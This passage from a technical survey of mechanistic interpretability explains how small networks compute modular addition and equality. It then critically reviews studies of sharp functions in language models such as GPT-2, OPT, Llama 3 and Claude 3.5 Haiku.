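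Adding angles requires products such as cos(ωa)cos(ωb), and attention can multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this ability by fixing the attention weights, so that the MLP layer received only the sum of the two points, or equivalently their midpoint. These networks still learned the task for p = 59, but by a different method.

The midpoint's coordinates follow from the rule for adding two cosines:

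(cos ωa + cos ωb)/2 = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2)

The rule for sines is the same, except that it ends in sin(ω(a + b)/2). The midpoint therefore lies in the direction ω(a + b)/2, which is half the angle the network needs, or in the opposite direction if cos(ω(a − b)/2) is negative. Its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and cutting the circle along these lines gives the slices that Zhong and colleagues call a pizza.

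The network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values can do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most 0.17. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is approximately

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b))

A second difference of absolute values, with the axes turned by 45°, gives the matching sine. On a 12-hour clock, the following pairs all add up to 4:

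| a, b | Midpoint (x, y) | \|cos(ω(a − b)/2)\| | \|x\| − \|y\| | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | (0.43, 0.75) | 0.87 | −0.32 | −0.43 |
| 0, 4 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 10, 6 | (−0.25, −0.43) | 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 11, 5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| is unrelated to the answer. It appears because an absolute value scales with its input, so a midpoint near the centre of the circle produces a weak signal. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 11 and 5, produce no signal.

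Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify the algorithm. When they kept only one circle of a network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular values of a − b. The formula with the |cos| factor explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% without it. With three circles the accuracy was 91.4%, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on the others. For example, two numbers 26 apart have factors of 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34 on this network's three circles.

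When Zhong and colleagues varied how freely attention could work, networks switched fairly abruptly between the two algorithms. More attention favoured the clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch to it. These two algorithms don't account for every network, however. Among transformers that solved the task, only about 34% of those with one layer and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines and more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained.

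The two algorithms may also be more similar than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines one of the pizza networks and a clock network. A wave with k = 15 repeats every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds to a also responds to a ± 4. The group of neurons with this period narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number, and groups with other periods narrow it down further. On this view, both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. This explains how the circles work together, but the |cos| factor still distinguishes the two algorithms within each circle, and how the MLP layer produces that factor remains to be explained.

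### An MLP layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one pizza network and found that it used 44 hidden units for a single circle, although the formula with absolute values needs only eight ReLU neurons. They showed numerically that the 44 units together approximate a cosine of the doubled angle, but did not explain why these weights do so. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained why for a closely related network, a one-layer transformer with fixed attention and 512 neurons.

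Nearly every neuron in this network works on one main circle. Let s = ω(a + b)/2 be the direction of the midpoint. Apart from the distance factor, neuron i outputs ReLU(cos(s + φ_i)), where φ_i is the neuron's own angle. It adds this output times cos(ωc + 2φ_i) to the logit for c. The angle in the output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in the input weights, and the angles φ_i are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

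With many evenly spread angles, the sum over neurons is close to an integral over all angles:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

The integral runs over one full turn. The proof takes three steps:

1. Substitute θ = s + φ. Everything repeats after a full turn, so the limits can stay as they are. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − D), where D = 2s − ωc = ω(a + b − c).
2. Expand it as cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the second term integrates to zero.
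3. ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ from −π/2 to π/2 and is zero elsewhere. The integral of cos θ cos 2θ over that range is ⅔, which leaves ⅔ cos D.

If the midpoint is on the other side of the centre, s shifts by half a turn. The doubled angle then shifts by a full turn, so the result is the same.

The eight-neuron formula is a coarse approximation of this integral. Its four absolute values correspond to eight ReLU neurons spaced 45° apart, each with an output angle twice its input angle. The eight-neuron sum can differ from the integral by up to 18% of the peak value. With 44 evenly spaced neurons, the largest error would be about 0.5%. Extra neurons therefore make the result smoother, and no small subset of the neurons can be singled out as the circuit.

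Yip and colleagues then bounded the error of the real network. They treated each neuron as a rectangle under the curve, with a width set by its weights and a height equal to the curve's value at φ_i. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at any point φ within the rectangle's width, the curve and the rectangle's top differ by at most 2|φ − φ_i|. Adding this up over all rectangles gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. A further term covers output angles that aren't exactly doubled. The calculation needs one pass over the neurons instead of a run of the network on all 3,481 pairs.

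| Value of k | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proven bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so any bound below 100% is better than assuming the neurons contribute nothing. The bounds are 10 to 20 times larger than the measured errors because worst cases add up, as they did in Gross and colleagues' proofs. In the network, a region with too much total width often lies next to one with too little, and their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to account for this.

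The bound does not guarantee that the network adds correctly, because the table covers only part of the computation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the table covers only the |x|/2 term, for each neuron's main circle. It leaves out the x/2 term, the biases and the residual connection around the MLP layer.

The linear half turned out to matter. The complete logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network has no attention with which to multiply. For the part that comes from |x|/2 the order is reversed, at 0.85 against 0.99. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

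−cos(ω(a − b)) cos(ω(a + b − c))

For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, cos(ω(a − b)) is −1, so this term supports the right answer where the pizza formula has no signal. Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction as a set of "accompanying pizzas", though their network was still 99.7% accurate without them.

The description fits many, but not all, of the networks from 151 training runs. In 100 of the runs, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In those runs, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles.

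### Kinks that don't act as switches

You can roughly infer a neuron's role from the position of its kink in the subtraction network, but you can infer very little from it in the addition network. There, neurons switch on and off all round the circle as a + b changes, but none of them marks a boundary between one answer and the next, and the sum of their outputs changes smoothly.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested how much the kink matters. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs for p = 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without any retraining:

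| Function at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 100% |
| \|x\| | 100% |
| x² | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

The square works perfectly, although it has no kink and never switches off; guessing would score 4.3%. The activation function needs a part that is the same for x and −x. Neurons on opposite sides of the circle have the same output weights, because doubling their angles makes them coincide. Together they compute ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, and the parts that change sign with z cancel. The pair of opposed neurons that was missing from the subtraction network is therefore present here many times. These pairs produce the |cos| factor, but the corner of the absolute value plays no special role. Zhong and colleagues' experiments with GELU, which has no corner, gave very similar results to those with ReLU.

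The output of He and colleagues' network is nonetheless sharp. The 512 neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies, and cosines of all frequencies cancel everywhere except where they all peak. For neurons that square their input and have evenly spread angles, He and colleagues prove that the logit for c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For p = 23 and two different numbers, the right answer scores 10.5, the answers 2a and 2b score 4.75, and all others score −1. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator function". Softmax can hide the flaw if the logits are large enough, since the right answer always leads.

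The false peaks come from the dependence on a − b, and they also give another way to understand Yip and colleagues' correction. By the rule for adding cosines, the correction term equals

−½[cos(ω(c − 2a)) + cos(ω(c − 2b))]

which lowers the scores of exactly these two wrong answers. Their network has only four main circles and so cannot produce He and colleagues' clean pattern, but it appears to counteract the same fault.

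*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks trained on modular addition can have input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly. In these networks, the output angle is the sum of the two input angles. When both inputs share one set of weights, their angles are equal, so the output angle is double the input angle, as in the doubling rule.

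The title refers to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. The angles are largely in place before the network generalises, and even in networks that never generalise because of wrong labels. Idealised networks built from the extracted angles reached 95.8% accuracy, although the trained networks themselves reached only 0.40%. But the idealised waves add some structure of their own. The angles contain enough information to rebuild the algorithm, but this alone doesn't show that the trained network was already running it.

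### Equality that transfers to new items

None of these networks could handle a number token missing from training, because the token's vector would be arbitrary. A rule for equality should also work on inputs that were not in training. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained MLPs with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons to detect whether two vectors, z₁ and z₂, are the same. The vectors, which they call symbols, are random lists of d numbers. They trained the networks on pairs from a fixed set of L symbols and tested them only on new symbols.

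Tong and Pehlevan first built a solution by hand from four neurons without biases. Let A and B be the sums of the entries of z₁ and z₂. The network computes

f = |A + B| − ρ|A − B|

with two neurons for each absolute value, and answers "same" if f is positive. For two identical vectors the second term is zero, so f is 2|A|. For two different random vectors, f is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan(ρ), which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and 99.4% for ρ = 100. A network with more neurons can repeat the comparison along other directions, which should catch many of the remaining cases.

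Like the simplest equality score for whole numbers, this rule uses the absolute value of a difference. But it accepts any difference smaller than |A + B|/ρ, whereas a tent on a − b has a fixed width. Telling 47 from 46 requires ρ above 93, and telling 470 from 469 requires ρ above 939. The rule works on random vectors because near misses are rare among them. Good accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence that a network could separate neighbouring numbers.

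Whether training finds such a rule depends on how much the hidden neurons change during training, which Tong and Pehlevan call richness. They controlled it with one parameter that rescales the output and the learning rate. In rich training, the two halves of a neuron's input weights, one for each vector, become nearly parallel if the neuron supports "same" and nearly opposite if it supports "different". These weights produce the sums and differences used in the hand-built solution. In lazy training, the weights stay close to their random starting values, and the network can use only crude statistical differences between "same" and "different" pairs.

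The effect on transfer is large. Tong and Pehlevan's formula for rich networks predicts an accuracy on new symbols of 75% after training on two symbols and about 97.5% after five, whatever the length d of the vectors. Their simulations closely matched these predictions. For lazy networks, they prove that the number of training symbols needed grows no faster than d², and their simulations were consistent with this bound.

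The theory for the rich case is less complete. The proof that the weights become parallel or opposite applies to neurons that square their input and have fixed output weights, in the limit of very many symbols. The accuracy formula for ReLU networks depends on an approximation that Tong and Pehlevan describe as heuristic.

They also added noise, so that two copies of the same symbol were no longer identical. With enough training symbols, the rich networks came close to the best possible accuracy on new symbols. A tolerant test works better in this version of the task, because a tent so narrow that it accepts only exact equality would reject nearly every matching pair.

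In tests with images, richer networks again needed fewer examples to recognise when two random dot patterns or two shapes made of five squares were the same, even if one shape was rotated. Richer training also generally helped in a task with photographs, where "same" meant that both showed the same kind of object, but the richest network did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted to the limited number of training images.

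## Sharp functions in pretrained language models

Nearly every network so far learned one narrow task, and most used ReLU neurons. A language model trained on ordinary text uses the same neurons for many tasks, and its activation function is usually not ReLU:

| Model | Activation function | What researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GELU | Comparing years, routing tokens |
| OPT | ReLU | Token position |
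| Llama 3 and 3.2 | SwiGLU | Arithmetic |
| Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GELU | Arithmetic |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Breaking lines |

Among the models with a known activation function, only the OPT family has neurons with true kinks, so ReLU constructions describe the others only approximately.

### Later years in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit year above 32. Over 10,000 sentences, the total probability of valid years exceeded that of invalid years by an average of 81.7 percentage points, so invalid years received at most about 9% of the probability on average.

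The cutoff is also sharp. On average, the year just after the start year was 6.0 percentage points more likely than the year just before it. This is about the size of a complete step, because GPT-2 gives higher probability to end years within 15 to 20 years of the start, and 90% of the probability shared evenly among 15 years would be 6% each.

To find the responsible parts, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to 01 along chosen paths through the network. A part that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, which makes the predictions worse. They identified a circuit made up of the last four MLP layers, numbered 8 to 11, and a handful of attention heads. The probability difference was still 72.7% when only the paths in this circuit received the real start year, but fell to −36.6% when only the rest of the network received it.

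The attention heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, layer 11 raises the logits of roughly the next 50 years, and layer 8 affects the output mainly through the later layers. These results are good causal evidence that the MLP layers make the comparison.

The neurons in layer 10 produce the right pattern only in combination. One of the most important neurons raises the scores of late end years whatever the start year. Another lowers the scores of all years when the start year is near the end of the century. Together, the top ten neurons produce a rough version of the pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one, with a consistent rise from the start year to the next.

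Much of this follows from simple algebra. When the start year is s, neuron k adds a_k(s)·o_k(e) to the logit for end year e, where a_k(s) is the neuron's activation and o_k(e) is the effect of its output vector on that logit. Because o_k(e) doesn't depend on s, a single neuron can't move the cutoff as s changes. Giving all valid years one score and all invalid years a lower one, for 97 start years, takes about 97 neurons. The best ten would capture about 98% of this pattern's sum of squares, with most of the error near the cutoff. Almost any mechanism would therefore look blurred with ten neurons and sharper with 200, so the sharpening doesn't show that the neurons form ramps.

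It is also unclear whether the layer uses a continuous feature. At its input, the vectors for successive start years lie in order along a curve, but removing the dimensions that contain this curve had little effect on performance. Hanna and colleagues also removed all the information about the year that a linear readout could extract from the heads' outputs, and the probability difference fell only to 64.7%. Nonlinear neurons can use information that a linear readout misses, so an ordered representation may still matter. But the layer could also work as a lookup table with an entry for each year token.

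The circuit is active in some contexts where it gives the wrong answer. When the sentence says that a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and predicts a year after YY. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", the model relies on other components and repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism falls between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

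### The same circuit through transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced layer 10 with a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the original with few active units, called features. They ranked the features by how much their activations varied across 100 start years, kept the top k, and set the rest to zero. They did the same with the original neurons.

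With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did better than the same number of neurons, and a handful recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature, which raises the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. The most important features are active for start years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow. They get their input through head 1 in layer 9, which Hanna and colleagues had also found.

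A few range features could form a coarse staircase, but this experiment can't show whether they reproduce GPT-2's sharp cutoff. Dunefsky and colleagues measured only the probability difference, which can be perfect without a sharp cutoff. Suppose a model gives the same output for every start year from 40 to 49, spreading its probability evenly over 50 to 69. Its probability difference is 100%, but the jump in probability from the year before the start year to the year after it averages only 0.5 percentage points, compared with GPT-2's 6.0. Reporting this jump for each k would show how many features the cutoff needs.

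In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at this interpretability company trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. It has 589,824 features, of which about 79 are active at a time. They selected influential features on a single prompt, with the start year 1711, and then plotted the effect of each feature for about 100 start years:

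| Start years for which the feature matters | Effect on end years |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Raises years above 12, especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Raises years from 10 to about 30, lowers later ones |
| 11 only | Raises years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Raises low years, lowers high ones |
| Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones |

The first feature promotes 62 even when the start year is 90, so it doesn't compare anything. The fourth works against the right answer for many start years.

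Goodfire notes that its strongest features depend less on the start year than Hanna and colleagues' neurons do, while other features respond to a much narrower range. Hanna and colleagues say that no individual neuron computes greater-than, but Goodfire describes three of their neurons as showing clear greater-than behaviour.

Some of the difference probably comes from choosing features on one prompt. If the start year is always 11, a feature that favours every year above 12 is just as useful as one that compares each year with the start year. Cross-layer transcoders also tend towards lookup tables, as the hand-built XOR example showed, which may explain the feature for 1711 alone. Both kinds of transcoder use ReLU, so any kinks in their features come from the transcoders, not from GPT-2.

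Goodfire's analysis includes no ablations. If GPT-2 itself relies on something like the narrow feature, subtracting that feature's output from the residual stream should make the cutoff for 1711 less sharp but leave the cutoff for 1741 unchanged.

### Neurons that respond to position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either on or outputs exactly zero. They recorded how often each neuron was on at each of 2,048 token positions, in encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code.

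They selected neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is on. If a neuron is always on at a share q of positions and always off at the rest, its mutual information is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is at most 0.69. Their cutoff was 0.05, so if they used natural logarithms, they would have missed a neuron that perfectly detects a set of fewer than about 18 positions.

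Many of the selected neurons are on only before or only after some position. A ReLU neuron does this if the residual stream represents the position t along a straight line. Other neurons, mostly in the smaller models, switch on and off several times as t grows. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons are on over similar but shifted ranges that together cover every position.

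A neuron can turn on and off repeatedly as position increases if the position vectors lie along a curve. OPT learns a separate vector for each position, so the vectors need not lie on a line. For example, if they trace a circle, a neuron can compute ReLU(cos(ωt + φ) − b), where t is the position. This neuron is on in evenly spaced ranges of t, with b setting their width and φ their location. Voita and colleagues did not test this possible explanation.

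They call such neurons indicator functions of position, but they recorded only whether each neuron was on, not how strongly it activated. The example neuron outputs a rounded hump over each range instead of a flat 1. Its on-off pattern is sharp, but a later layer would still need something like a ramp to turn the hump into a 0-or-1 value.

When Voita and colleagues trained their own version of the 125-million-parameter model, repeated ranges appeared late, between 150,000 and 300,000 batches into training. Single cutoffs appeared much earlier. This order fits the tendency of gradient descent to learn coarse functions first. A version without position vectors learned single cutoffs but no repeated ranges. The largest OPT models don't have repeated ranges either, which suggests that they rely less on exact position.

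These neurons behave consistently across three very different kinds of text, which is strong evidence that they respond to position itself. But it doesn't show what the model uses them for. One could begin to find out by replacing the ten neurons' activations with those from another position and measuring which predictions change.

### Ranges and remainders in arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that compute the answers to prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, focusing on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in which every number up to 1,000 is a single token. In this model, attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

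About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to preserve most of this behaviour. Many respond to simple patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a digit pattern or the range of one operand. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

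Several broad patterns can together single out one number. Suppose the correct result is 158, and one neuron adds 1 to the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two patterns leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third. It therefore scores 3 while every other number scores at most 2, so the output is exact without any narrow tent. But some neurons still have to compute the remainders from the operands, and a remainder changes from each number to the next.

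A ReLU neuron whose only input is the difference d can't be active only when d is between 150 and 180. A SwiGLU unit in Llama 3 could come close, for example by computing SiLU(d − 150)·(180 − d), which is near zero below 150, positive between 150 and 180, and increasingly negative above 180. Nikankin and colleagues plot when the neurons are active but do not derive such formulas from the weights.

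Ninety-one percent of the top neurons matched at least one heuristic. The criterion is loose, requiring only more than 60% overlap between the prompts that most activate a neuron and the prompts that fit the heuristic.

The causal evidence is stronger, although its main measure is lenient. The reported circuit of attention heads and MLP layers has a faithfulness of 0.96, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced by its average scores 0. Faithfulness is calculated from the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If this ratio is 0.5 in the fully averaged model, a circuit that gives the correct answer a logit of 19.6 and a wrong answer the highest logit, 20, has a ratio of 0.98 and a faithfulness of 0.96, even though its answer is wrong. Accuracy on near misses would be a stricter measure.

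In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons work when a problem is written as Python code or a short story instead of symbols. They used three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On multiplication, the largest model solved 75% of problems in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

They found the most important neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer and replacing all other late-layer neurons with their average activations preserved nearly the full score. Removing the shared neurons made the score drop rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

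Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons fixed almost none. They infer that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

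The shared circuit is well supported, but the transfer test doesn't show where the failures begin. The late MLP layers write the answer, so copying their activations from a correct run may just copy the answer. The fault could lie earlier, for instance in attention heads that fail to deliver an operand. Copying the output of those heads without copying the MLP activations would help locate it.

The evidence that each neuron keeps its role across formats is also mixed. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in the largest model had exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats. This is a strict criterion because a neuron can have several labels. The average label overlap between two formats was 0.75, where 1 means identical.

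Direct tests for equality are rare among these neurons. For addition in the largest model, hundreds of shared neurons respond to remainders or ranges of the result. None responds to two identical operands in the symbolic format, and only six do in code and four in word problems. Addition rarely needs an equality test, so their rarity here doesn't show that language models lack them.

### Breaking lines at a fixed width

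*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, examines a task much closer to the bracket example, because the model has to count and then decide. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when the next line break will come in text with a fixed line width. Its input is tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to combine the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of the next word.

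The researchers found that the residual stream holds the character count on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. They explain the curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable. A simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose the model has to place counts from 0 to 150, using vectors of length at most 10:

| Arrangement | Distance between neighbouring counts |
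|---|---|
| Straight line from −10 to 10 | 0.13 |
| One turn of a circle | 0.42 |
| Two equal circles, one with one turn and one with four | 1.2 |

A curve therefore creates a larger margin between neighbouring counts, so later layers can separate them with shallower slopes. The last arrangement still needs the slow circle, because the fast one returns to the same point four times.

Attention does much of the work. In the early layers, several heads together add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Later heads compare the count c with the line width w. The weights that determine attention rotate one curve relative to the other, so the match is closest when the current line has a particular number of characters left. On a single circle covering 150 counts, the attention score would be proportional to

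cos(2π(w − c − m)/150)

where m is the number of remaining characters at which the score peaks. One such score changes slowly with c, but several heads with different values of m can together estimate the remaining space more precisely. The softmax then turns each score into an attention weight, much as it did for nested lists in OpenAI's sparse model.

The last step is to compare the space left, r, with the length of the next word, ℓ. The model represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A logit proportional to ℓ − r would be enough, without any ramp or tent.

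The researchers tested their account by intervening on the model's representation of the count and observing its line-break predictions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting heads and distort the model's estimate of the line's length. They compare these sequences to visual illusions.

They also found a family of features that respond to overlapping bands of character counts. Like transcoder features, these come from a sparse dictionary trained on the model's activations and are not individual neurons. The bands resemble wide, rounded tents, but the study doesn't establish that MLP neurons build them from kinks. This is difficult for outside researchers to check, partly because Anthropic has not published the model's weights or activation function.

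### Binary routing in GPT-2 small

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, asks whether the MLP layers of GPT-2 small behave like smooth functions or like switches. The paper starts from Balestriero and Baraniuk's 2018 theorem that a network with piecewise-linear activations divides its input space into regions and computes one affine function in each. Balogh argues that the boundaries between these regions act as binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing, while the signals remain continuous.

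For each layer, Balogh fitted the best linear map from the MLP's input to its output and treated the remaining error as the nonlinear part. Polynomials up to degree 7 explained at most 6% of the variance of this part in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. (The abstract gives 6% as the limit for highly nonlinear layers in general.)

This failure is weak evidence for switches. The main fits compressed the input to 50 dimensions, where a complete cubic has 23,426 terms, but used only about 7,000 training tokens. A fit with 10 dimensions did no better, but it ignored most of the directions that neurons could read. A layer with many ordinary kinks in different directions could fail the same test without making any yes-or-no decisions.

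The more interesting result concerns eight neurons in the last layer, layer 11. Seven are usually on when the layer is close to linear. The eighth, N2123, is usually on when it is not. Balogh counted a neuron as on if its GELU output was above 0.1, and grouped 500,000 tokens by how many of the seven were on:

| Default neurons on | N2123 on | Average size of the MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
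|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a larger rise means the model depends more on the layer. The last column is causal evidence that these eight neurons indicate when the layer matters, but they don't appear to control it. Setting N2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh describes the neuron as diagnostic rather than causal.

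The pattern in the table also looks more like a gradual change than a switch between two modes. The output size and the effect of removing the layer both rise step by step as fewer default neurons are on. Even with all seven on, removing the layer raises perplexity by 10.1%, so its contribution there can't be mere noise, as Balogh suggests.

The neurons are not clearly binary either. On average, the seven default neurons have outputs above 0.01 on 79% of tokens, but above 1 on only 23%. Their outputs therefore lie between 0.01 and 1 on more than half of the tokens, which corresponds to pre-activations between about 0.02 and 1.14. This range is in the curved part of GELU, between the two nearly straight parts where it behaves like a switch.

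Several of the headline numbers are less impressive when compared with a baseline. On 95.7% of the tokens where N2123 or default neuron N2 is on, the other is off. If the two neurons were independent, the figure would still be about 89%, because N2123 is rarely on. Balogh also reports that the on-off values of eight neurons predict whether a token is in the most nonlinear quarter with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for their exact activations. Always guessing that it isn't gives 75%, so even the exact activations held little information about this. The exact activations predicted the size of the MLP's output better than the on-off values did, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.22.

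The strongest control used 1,000 random groups, each with one rarely active neuron and seven often active ones. In the real group, the rate at which N2123 was on differed by 94.3 percentage points between when none of the default neurons were on and when all seven were. The largest difference in any random group was 53.5 points. However, Balogh chose the real neurons because their activity changed most between linear and nonlinear tokens, which makes a strong relationship between them more likely. A fairer control would apply the same selection rule to other data or networks.

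A change in which neurons are active doesn't by itself show that a layer's output changes sharply. Even at a true kink, the output of a piecewise-linear layer changes slope but doesn't jump, so two tokens on opposite sides of a boundary can have different activation patterns and almost the same output. To show that the layer computes a sharp function, one would have to move the residual stream gradually across the boundary and measure how quickly the output changes.

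Balogh did not find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 small. Index numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the negative result is weak evidence that larger models lack similar groups. Balogh leaves searching each model for its own group to future work.
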